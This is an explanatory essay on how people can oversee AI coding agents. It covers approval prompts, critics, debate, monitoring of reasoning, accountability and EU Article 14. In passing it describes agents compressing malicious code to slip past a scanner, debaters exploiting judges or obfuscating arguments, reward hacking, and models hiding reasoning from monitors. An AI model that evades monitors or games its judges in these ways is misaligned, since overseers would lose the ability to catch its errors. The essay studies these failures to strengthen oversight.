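The labellers graded finished solutions, so they could see where each step led. Uesato and colleagues also gave their labellers the correct solution. OpenAI's researchers chose many of the solutions because they were convincing but had the wrong answer, and estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful. It also made mistakes common in the solutions the labellers saw. A person answering approval prompts, by contrast, sees mostly harmless commands, becomes less attentive, and has to decide before the command runs.

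Mistakes also matter less in labelling. Uesato and colleagues had several people grade some of the same solutions and threw out about a fifth of their data, because the labellers disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. Any wrong label that remains has only a small effect, because the model learns from thousands of others. But a developer who mistakenly approves action 143 can't discard that approval after the agent has deleted the payment records.

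The largest difference is that a reward model can apply people's judgments to work they have never seen. OpenAI's labellers graded 75,000 solutions. OpenAI then generated 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems, and the reward model could score all 930,000 without another human label. Someone who approves an agent's actions live has to judge every action themselves.

In MONA, approvals are part of training, so the overseer can take as long as needed to give them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could even set up a prediction market or commission a research project to judge a single action, which would take too long for an agent waiting at an approval prompt.

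The shop's developer could use the same approach. She could collect a few hundred actions from past repairs, add some dangerous ones on purpose, and label them when she has time to look up what each would have done. An automated reviewer trained on her labels could then check every action as it came up, including number 143. She would have to test it on actions it had not seen, and it might still miss kinds of mistake she had not thought to include. Whoever trains the agent should also be careful about rewarding it for passing the reviewer's checks. Farquhar and colleagues describe how an agent trained this way could learn to compress malicious code so that a scanner no longer recognises it.

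## How scalable oversight helps people judge work they cannot check alone

If the developer doesn't trust a reviewer to check the agent's steps, she could judge only the finished repair. That would spare her the 90 prompts and leave the agent free to choose its method. But she would have to tell in time whether the repair is good or only looks good. The gift-card repair passes its tests, so she might learn of its fault only weeks later, when the shop's accounts don't add up.

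People often miss flaws in finished work even when finding flaws is their only job. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which labellers criticised short summaries of stories and articles. Some of the summaries' writers had deliberately included a flaw and tried to hide it. The labellers could consult the source text and take as long as they liked, but they found the planted flaw only 27% of the time. A model trained on the approval of such people may learn to produce the flaws they overlook.

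Scalable oversight is a set of methods that help people judge AI work that is too hard or too long for them to check unaided. Most of these methods assume that a person can check the help more easily than the work itself. For example, a person may need all day to find a bug in a long program but only a minute to confirm one that somebody has pointed out. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people discussed difficult questions with an unreliable chatbot. The participants did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they had done without it, which most combinations of people and AI don't achieve.

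### Splitting a judgment into smaller questions

One approach is to split a question that is too big for a person into questions small enough to answer. "Is this repair safe to release?" might become "does it stop repeated charges?" and "does it leave genuine purchases alone?" The second question is still too broad, so a model splits it further, perhaps into questions like "what happens to two equal charges with different order numbers?" The developer sees that question beside the few lines of code that determine the answer, and decides only whether the model's answer is right. Software or another model then combines the small answers into a verdict on the repair.

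Researchers call this decomposition. People can repeat it at increasing levels of difficulty by training a model on simple tasks they can evaluate, then using that model to help them evaluate harder ones. The labellers who judged mathematical solutions one step at a time used a basic form of decomposition.

The verdict can be wrong even when every small answer is right, because nobody asked about equal charges. Small errors also add up, as they do over the steps of a long task. And some faults appear only when the parts are combined, like the two sensible edits in different files that together break the shop's refunds.

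### Having a model write critiques

A critique is a written claim that a piece of work has a particular fault. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. A reader checking this unaided has to redo the whole sum. But if the critique is that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4, the reader only has to check that 5 and 9 make 14 in that column and that nothing carries into it.

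The developer would see a claim such as "this rule also cancels the second of two genuine purchases" next to the line of code it refers to. She would then decide whether the claim is true and how much it matters.

When labellers in the summary experiment saw up to eight critiques written by a model, they found 45% of the planted flaws, compared with 27% without help, in about the same time. To check whether labellers were just accepting whatever the model suggested, the writers of the misleading summaries judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques from labellers with help and 73% from those without, so the help did not noticeably lower the standard. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The model was also better at telling that a summary was flawed than at naming the flaw, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that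 larger models closed this gap. A supervisor therefore can't assume that work is sound because a critic reports no flaws.

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. They paid programmers to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The trained critic still caught substantially more of the bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

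The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. When programmers edited the critic's drafts, the critiques stayed about as thorough but contained fewer false claims. The programmers often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so their main contribution was rejecting false claims, which is much less work than reviewing a whole program.

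McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second person rated answers first judged flawless that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. If it flagged half of the answers and the rest were fine, reviewers would have found serious problems in 12% of the whole set, still twice the rate for a second person working alone. Some reviewers may also have lowered a rating because they had just read a complaint about the answer.

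The code in this study was short and confined to a single file, so it was very different from a 200-action repair. Real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to explain in a comment. But the broad finding that a model catches more than the people paid to check also held for working agents in Anthropic's comparison of testers with its automated reviewer.

### A debate that comes down to two order numbers

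A critic may be wrong, and the developer may not know enough to tell. In a debate, a second model can rebut the critic. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, with a person or a weaker model as judge. Exposing the other's mistakes helps each debater win.

Suppose one model defends the payment repair and another attacks it. At each stage the defender has to state what its claim rests on, and the attacker has to choose which part to dispute. The argument might narrow like this:

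| Claim in dispute | What the developer would have to check |
|---|---|
| The repair stops the double charges and does no other harm | All the code the agent changed, and how it behaves |
| The new rule never cancels a genuine purchase | The rule and the shop's payment history |
| All 40 pairs of equal charges in the log were single purchases billed twice | 40 pairs of payments |
| The £25 charges at 2.10 and 2.15 p.m. on 3 March were one purchase | Two order numbers |

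The developer looks up the two order numbers and compares them. If they differ, the customer bought two gift cards, so the new rule would have cancelled a genuine sale and the defender loses the whole debate. This one comparison settles a question about 200 actions, and the developer didn't have to think of the test herself.

If the numbers match, the attacker loses, but the developer hasn't checked the other 39 pairs. She is relying on the attacker to have chosen the best example it could find. That is reasonable only if the attacker can find a bad pair when there is one, and tries to win.

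If an argument has 1,024 steps and the attacker picks the faulty half in each round, ten rounds reduce it to a single step for a person to check. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), theorists have proved that some debates of this formal kind need only a few human judgments to catch a wrong claim. Because a person may carry out a check incorrectly, the paper allows for two error rates, one for the check and one for the person. If a check passes a false claim 10% of the time and the person carries it out wrongly another 5%, the person misses the falsehood at most about 15% of the time. Three independent checks would reduce that to about 0.3%.

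The narrowing fails when the attacker can tell that a conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. If it has to guess which half contains the fault, it reaches the right step after ten rounds only once in 1,024 attempts. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated. A dishonest debater could make one on purpose by building a case too long and tangled for its opponent to search.

### Judging stories they had not read

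Most experiments use a looser form of debate, in which the judge reads the whole argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two models a science-fiction story and asked them to argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not see the story. The debaters had three rounds and 900 words between them, and software marked which of their quotations came from the story.

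The researchers compared debate to a setup in which a single adviser, a model, argued for one answer while the judge questioned it. The adviser defended the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had besides the question and two answers | Correct, human judges | Correct, AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

People who can read the stories answer at least 89% of the questions about them correctly, and human judges who followed a debate came close to that without reading the stories. The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, but more accurate in debates, because the models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

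This matters for outcome-level supervision because a developer who reads an agent's closing report and decides whether to accept it is in much the same position as someone with a single adviser. She may also be easy to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims if their listeners started out unsure. Only people who were already confident of the truth were harder to persuade of a falsehood. People tend to ask AI systems about things they are unsure of, so they often lack the confidence that would protect them.

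However, the comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because few agents give a wrong report half the time. A developer who always believes an agent that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time. Some of debate's advantage may also come just from hearing both sides. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions a test in which the judge heard a separate adviser for each answer, and this setup did better than the other alternatives to debate.

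Khan and colleagues stress that their result depends on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story, and the judge would have had no way to tell. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had read the text, whereas future models may also reason better than the people judging them. The researchers don't know whether debate would work with models that set out to deceive.

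### What happened without a hidden text

Later studies removed the hidden text. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues replaced the human judges with weak AI models and tested debate on many kinds of task. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the judge and debaters had the same information. They also cite a 2026 finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

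Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life, about which many people hold false beliefs. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements. Debate raised the share of people who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser made no clear difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

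The debate result is encouraging because people changed their minds in the right direction, but random guessing would score 50%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate and 80 heard a single adviser, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance. The judges in this experiment had only the arguments, with no verified quotations, which may be why they did so much worse than the judges of the science-fiction debates, although the questions and judges also differed.

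Several judges did better than one if they voted separately. When the researchers combined the judges' answers and gave confident answers more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

AI judges were less dependable than human ones. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but it lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, and most of the other models changed little. In panels of copies of one model, judges were more likely to abandon a right answer when the majority was wrong than to abandon a wrong answer when the majority was right. Panels of different models did better. A company that automates the judge to save money therefore can't assume that debate will help the AI judge as it helps people.

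Researchers have also begun to train models with rewards produced by debates. In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues report that this training improved mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary feedback from an AI judge. The newer work has confirmed that debate can help people and improve training, but not that it works equally well with any judge.

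### Chains of overseers

All these methods become harder as the agent gets further ahead of the person checking it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025), pairs of models of different strength play games in which one oversees the other. The games include debate, the party game Mafia and a search for hidden backdoors in code. The paper measures skill with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If the overseer's rating is *d* points below that of the other model, its chance of winning is

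1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d ÷ 400)).

An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, at the same gap in ability, overseers succeeded more often at debate than at any other game, but their success rate fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger.

One proposed solution is a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next. Whether this helps depends on how far the game favours the overseer. With no such advantage, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps of 200 makes things worse, because the overseer wins each step 24% of the time and both steps only 6%. But suppose the overseer has an easier job, worth 400 points:

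| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best in this invented case. Adding more steps makes each one safer but gives the chain more places to fail. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but related models may miss the same errors. A developer who has a second model check the first, and a third check the second, may be no safer than if she had used one good critic.

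### Detailed evidence and few decisions

These methods use detailed evidence, down to a single digit or order number, but require only a few decisions from the person. The judges in the science-fiction debates read at most 900 words, which takes about four minutes, instead of a story that would take more than 20 minutes. Approval prompts also show details, but in the order the agent reaches them. In a debate, an opponent that has examined the whole work picks the detail most likely to reveal a fault.

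When a critic selects what a human reviewer sees, faults become more common in the work she checks. If one command in 90 is dangerous and the critic flags five, including that one, then one in five of the commands she sees is dangerous, which should make it easier to catch. The critic could still flag the wrong five, so somebody needs to measure what it misses.

In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges who could comment or question the debaters after every round and those who only read the finished transcript were equally accurate. The researchers found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure of.

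Judges' confidence also helped show when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues kept only judgments made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with lower accuracy, which rose from 61% to 74%. By contrast, the programmers were almost as confident when they missed silent defects as when they fixed them. Hearing the best case against an answer may make a person's confidence more informative, and an organisation could then send the doubtful cases to someone with more time or knowledge.

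These experiments dealt with finished answers, so they don't solve the problem of learning too late. In principle, the same methods could examine a plan, or a single irreversible action before it runs. A critic might object that action 143 would delete records from the live database. The debate would quickly narrow to which server the command names, which the developer could look up. She would decide on that one step before it ran, without having approved the 142 actions before it. But researchers would need to test this with working agents, where a debate takes time and computing power and the critic has to notice the danger.

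### When an agent's reasoning no longer shows

A critic that reviews an agent often relies on the reasoning the agent writes as it works. In the payment example, the agent's reasoning includes the assumption that the database is a test copy, so a critic could quote and check that assumption. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

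Models' written reasoning has been so informative partly because of a technical limit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that nearly all leading models can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work before producing the next piece of text. For a longer chain of reasoning, they have to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division, and a monitor can read those results too.

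This advantage is shrinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models before release and reported its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Newer models can solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at keeping particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, and in simulated tests they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these changes came faster than they had expected.

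The institute tested what models can do when researchers instruct them to, so its results don't show how often agents hide their reasoning in ordinary work. Models still have difficulty controlling what they write over very long stretches. The institute considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Critiques and smaller questions are weaker when they rest on the agent's own account of its thinking, because that account may be incomplete. If the agent assumes the database is a test copy but never writes this down, a critic can't quote the assumption, and the developer can't conclude from its absence that the agent didn't make it. A dispute that can be settled by a server's name or two order numbers is less affected, because the developer can look these up whatever the agent wrote.

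## Who is accountable when a person has approved each step

Critics and debates will miss some dangerous commands, and people will approve some of those. When one does serious damage, the owner of the business, its customers and perhaps a court will want to know who should answer for it.

Accountability is a duty to explain one's decisions to someone and to bear the consequences if the explanation isn't good enough. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) breaks this down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. It is fair to hold a person accountable for harm if she knew of the danger or could have found out, had a real chance to act differently, and made a decision that others can trace the harm to. People can have more or less knowledge and power, so several people may each deserve part of the blame.

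### One deleted database and 200 approvals

Suppose the shop's policy requires approval for all 200 actions in the payment repair, even those that only read a file. The developer approves every one, and this time action 143 deletes the whole live customer database. Nobody can usefully punish the agent or make it pay compensation. The parties that could be held accountable are the developer, the manager who set the policy and gave the agent access to the database, and the company that built the agent and designed its prompts.

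| Supervision | What the developer decided | When she should answer for the loss | What others should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-level | To allow each command, including the deletion | The prompt showed that the database was live, and she had time to read it | The manager for keeping no backup, the agent's maker for an unclear prompt |
| Intent-level | The goal, plan and limits | She let the agent change the live database without good reason | The agent's maker, if the agent broke a limit that its software should have enforced |
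| Outcome-level | Whether to accept the finished repair | She let the agent work unwatched where a mistake would be permanent | The manager for relying on a check that came too late |

The loss depended at least as much on earlier decisions about access and backups as on the approval of the deletion. Only step-level supervision leaves a record of that approval, and the earlier decisions are easier to overlook when the record seems to make clear who is accountable.

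Supervising plans or results can leave a different gap in accountability, because if nobody approved the deletion, everyone involved can blame the agent. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this habit of blaming the computer, along with the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody seems responsible when it fails. Approving a plan avoids this gap only if somebody also has to answer for the limits the plan sets.

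### How approval could weaken accountability

The argument against step approval has four premises:

1. People deserve blame for harm only as far as they could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. Someone who approves an agent's actions one at a time often can't recognise the harmful one, and has little power to prevent harm except by refusing.
3. Her approval still makes her the obvious person to blame.
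4. Designers and managers, who had more power to prevent the harm, can point to her approval and so have less reason to fix the system.

If all four are true, having a person approve every step makes it less likely that the right people will be held accountable for harm, even though every action has a named approver.

The premise about blame is widely accepted, although a company may owe its customers compensation even if nobody is to blame. Whether the developer could have recognised the danger depends on the prompt. If it read "this permanently deletes 40,000 customer records from the live database", she could fairly be held accountable for approving it. But most of Anthropic's testers approved even clearly dangerous commands, and fewer refused them late in a session. An employer that asks a developer for 200 approvals can expect her attention to lapse, so it shares the blame when it does.

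The other two premises are about how people assign blame in practice, and the evidence for them comes from well-known accidents and from governments' use of algorithms.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system she only partly controls fails. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Because the person takes the blame, people go on trusting the technology.

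In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and cooling water was draining away. The operators had no direct measure of the water level and inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. But the plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the commission also faulted the control room's design and how the plant was managed.

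In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. At very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

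Elish explains that regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A company could similarly argue that its agent worked correctly because it asked for approval first.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A preliminary federal report found that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Police said the driver had been streaming a television show, so she deserved some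 of the blame. But Uber had also given her a job that people do badly, watching for hours for an emergency that almost never came.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its software indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the public heard of the accidents. A saved copy of a misleading prompt might protect a developer in the same way.

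Elish chose famous accidents and studied public blame more than court decisions, so the cases show that moral crumple zones exist, but not how common they are. A developer also has more time than the pilots, who had less than five minutes, because an approval prompt waits for her answer. But her approval of the deletion is in the log, while the pilots never approved the autopilot's individual movements. Anyone who read only the log could blame the wrong person, as with the written reprimand that Svechin received for a sensible withdrawal.

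### When governments rely on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's individual decisions. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies promise, so the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe and shift the blame from the people who chose the algorithms to the staff who use them.

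In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies that made the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed the investigation, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. But he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the companies had far more say than the detective in whether the police used the system.

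Austria's public employment service praised the precision and objectivity of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers received. When people raised concerns, it described the algorithm as only a second opinion for staff to review. The agency could therefore take credit for the algorithm's successes and hold staff responsible for its mistakes.

Courts have also relied on human discretion to justify doubtful tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score that predicts whether an offender will be arrested again, as long as they used their own judgment. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the court should have asked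 whether it was good enough for that.

These cases show leaders using human oversight as a defence, but they don't show that the leaders would have been held accountable for the failures if no human had been involved. Detroit's police chief might have blamed the software instead. Still, the cases support the premise that a person's approval gives designers and managers an excuse.

Green proposes that an agency should publicly justify an algorithm with evidence that staff can oversee it as intended, and adopt it only after public review and approval. Under the same rule, before requiring 200 approvals, the shop's manager would have to test whether developers catch dangerous commands. If they missed most of those commands in the test, she could hardly blame the developer for missing one later.

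### What a name on each approval adds

Supporters of step approval can reply that someone who has to approve an action under her own name will look at it more carefully. If it goes wrong, others can check the log to see who allowed it and when. Someone who expects no such record might take more risks.

Some research suggests that accountability makes people more careful, but only under certain conditions. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if their audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and the reasoning behind the decision, and hasn't revealed its opinion. When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to go along with it. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always affects decisions,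 "but it's not always good".

Approval prompts meet few of these conditions. Usually, nobody asks the developer to explain an approval unless there is a disaster, and she knows her manager wants the repair finished. Higher stakes alone don't seem to make people careful either, judging by the developers of safety-critical systems surveyed by Wu and colleagues.

A recorded approval is also weak evidence of carelessness if careful people would often have made the same mistake. Suppose half of a company's developers are careful and approve 60% of dangerous commands, while the other half are careless and approve 95%. If a manager knows only that a developer approved one, the chance that she is careless rises from 50% to 95 ÷ 155, or about 61%, which is a poor basis for firing her. The manager would learn more from finding out what the prompt showed, how long she looked at it and what she checked.

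Deterrence also works best on people who can easily prevent harm. Spending two minutes on each of 200 commands would take the developer nearly seven hours. The manager could probably arrange a backup or withhold access to the live database in much less time. If the approvals lead everyone to blame the developer, the manager has less reason to take either precaution.

The case for named approvals is much stronger when there are few of them and each comes with good evidence. If the developer gets a single request to delete a database, can see that the database is live, and has time to check for a backup, it is fair to hold her accountable for her answer.

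### Judging people by how they decide or by what happens

A company could decide that approvals reveal too little and judge developers only by whether their agents do damage, which psychologists call outcome accountability. Under process accountability, a person instead answers for how she made a decision, however it turned out. She doesn't have to approve every step to do that. A developer might supervise only the plan and later explain how she chose its limits.

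Most early experiments favoured process accountability. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked people to estimate the attitudes of others. Those who expected to explain how they made their estimates gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting at a baseball player to get a hit, which tells him what to achieve but not how.

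*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews other experiments in which process accountability led people to consider more information and made them less likely to continue a failing project just because of what they had already spent on it. Someone who expects to defend her method has a reason to look for its weaknesses. She also has less reason to fear being blamed for bad luck, a fear that can make people anxious and rigid in their thinking.

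However, Patil and colleagues think these experiments may make process accountability look better than it is. Participants usually didn't know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to prepare for any criticism. Employees often do know, and can follow the approved method even when it is bad. Many of the experiments also promised people under process accountability a respectful interview, while those under outcome accountability might get only a bonus for good results, so the respect may have helped as much as the focus on process.

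The benefit also seems to depend on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in simple tasks, but not in complex ones where the meaning of one clue depends on others. Judging an agent's command is often complex in this way, since deleting a table may be harmless in a test database and disastrous in a live one. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports another experiment, which found no benefit.

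The best evidence for outcome accountability comes from a forecasting tournament. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues had 1,850 people predict world events over ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Everyone in the main experiment took the same forecasting training. The researchers then randomly assigned people to be judged on their accuracy, on how well they followed and explained good practice, or on both equally.

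They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often their explanations led a reader to change a forecast |
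|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

On a yes-or-no question, the gap between the top and bottom rows is like giving the right answer a 63% chance instead of 59%. The gap grew as the tournament went on, although the difference between individual forecasters was small. Forecasters who answered for their process were better at explaining themselves to others. Across all three groups, 85% of the changes readers made improved their forecasts.

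Forecasters who said they used the recommended methods were more accurate in every group, so the methods were probably sound. But the process score also rewarded signs of effort, such as the number of links in an explanation and clicks on news stories. People judged on accuracy could stop doing whatever didn't help. A manager who checks only that a developer opened every approval prompt might likewise encourage her to look diligent without finding more dangers.

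Chang and colleagues also compared forecasters who were accountable for accuracy with others who weren't accountable for anything. The accountable group did much better, scoring 0.282 against 0.411 (lower is better). This supports the general idea that accountability can improve judgment, but the other group received no feedback and, as the researchers acknowledge, was not a well-matched comparison.

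The forecasters had over 100 questions to learn from and received accuracy scores about three times a month. A developer gets similar feedback on ordinary bugs, but hardly any on rare disasters. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of losing a database in each session, and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. After 50 sessions, the careless developer has about a 60% chance of never having lost a database, and the careful one has about a 10% chance of having lost at least one. A company that looked only at results would often praise the careless developer and sometimes punish the careful one.

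For rare and serious harm, it would be better to ask how each developer chose the agent's permissions and made sure that a backup existed. Judging developers by results works better for common mistakes that someone can check. Accountability for process and accountability for results can be combined. In the tournament, people judged on both were about as accurate individually as those judged only on results.

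### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets the rules for human oversight of high-risk systems. In the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

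- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. A company could meet the article's requirements with good monitoring and a stop button if these suited the system's risks. The exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the rule would be disproportionate.

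Several of these requirements concern the knowledge and power that make accountability fair. Article 26 adds that an organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that gave its staff unreadable prompts and no time to check them would therefore struggle to defend itself by pointing to their approvals. But Article 14 doesn't specify what evidence would prove that people can oversee a system effectively. Green wants governments to demand such evidence before they use a system.

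These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A coding agent that repairs a shop's payment program probably won't count as high-risk.

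The rules generally do not apply to systems in use before these dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The main exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

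## Where to place human checks on an agent

Since Article 14 does not require approval of every action, a company that uses agents has to choose what its staff should check. Even a good check takes time and can add mistakes, so the company has to weigh these against the harm the check would prevent.

### When one more check pays

A check prevents harm only if the action would have done some and the reviewer notices. It takes up her time, and she will sometimes block an action that was fine. One more check therefore pays when

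p × H × c > R + (1 − p) × f × B.

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *H* is the size of the harm, and *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action. *R* is the cost of the review, *f* is the chance that the reviewer blocks a good action, and *B* is the loss from blocking it. Unlike the break-even calculation for overrides, this rule counts the reviewer's time.

Suppose an hour of the shop developer's time costs £60, so a 20-second prompt costs 33p. She catches 17% of harmful actions and blocks 1% of good ones. Each wrong block costs £5 in extra work, which adds about 5p per prompt. A prompt is therefore worth showing her only if it prevents more than 38p of harm on average.

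| | Ordinary edit | Deletion from a database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| Size of the harm | £500 | £50,000 |
| Expected harm (chance × size) | £1 | £500 |
| Harm that a check prevents on average | 17p | £85 |

With these invented figures, it makes sense to ask her about the deletion but not about the edit. Asking about the deletion would still be worthwhile if she were tired and caught only 5% of harmful actions, because the check would prevent £25 of harm on average.

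The formula leaves out the fact that each prompt makes her a little less likely to catch the next danger. If 100 prompts lower her chance of catching the deletion from 17% to 5%, each one lowers it by 0.12 percentage points on average. With £500 of expected harm, that comes to 60p a prompt, more than the prompt costs directly.

High stakes don't justify a check that has no chance of working. For the edit that made the second gift card free, *c* was close to zero until the developer could test the result.

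### Ten prompts or two hundred

Suppose the developer catches 17% of dangerous commands in her first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. If she reviews all 200 actions in the payment repair, her average is

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) ÷ 200 = 8%.

If she reviews only ten, her catch rate stays at 17%, but she can't catch anything in the other 190. Reviewing ten prevents more harm than reviewing all 200 if those ten account for more than about 47% of the total harm, because 17% of their harm is then more than 8% of the total.

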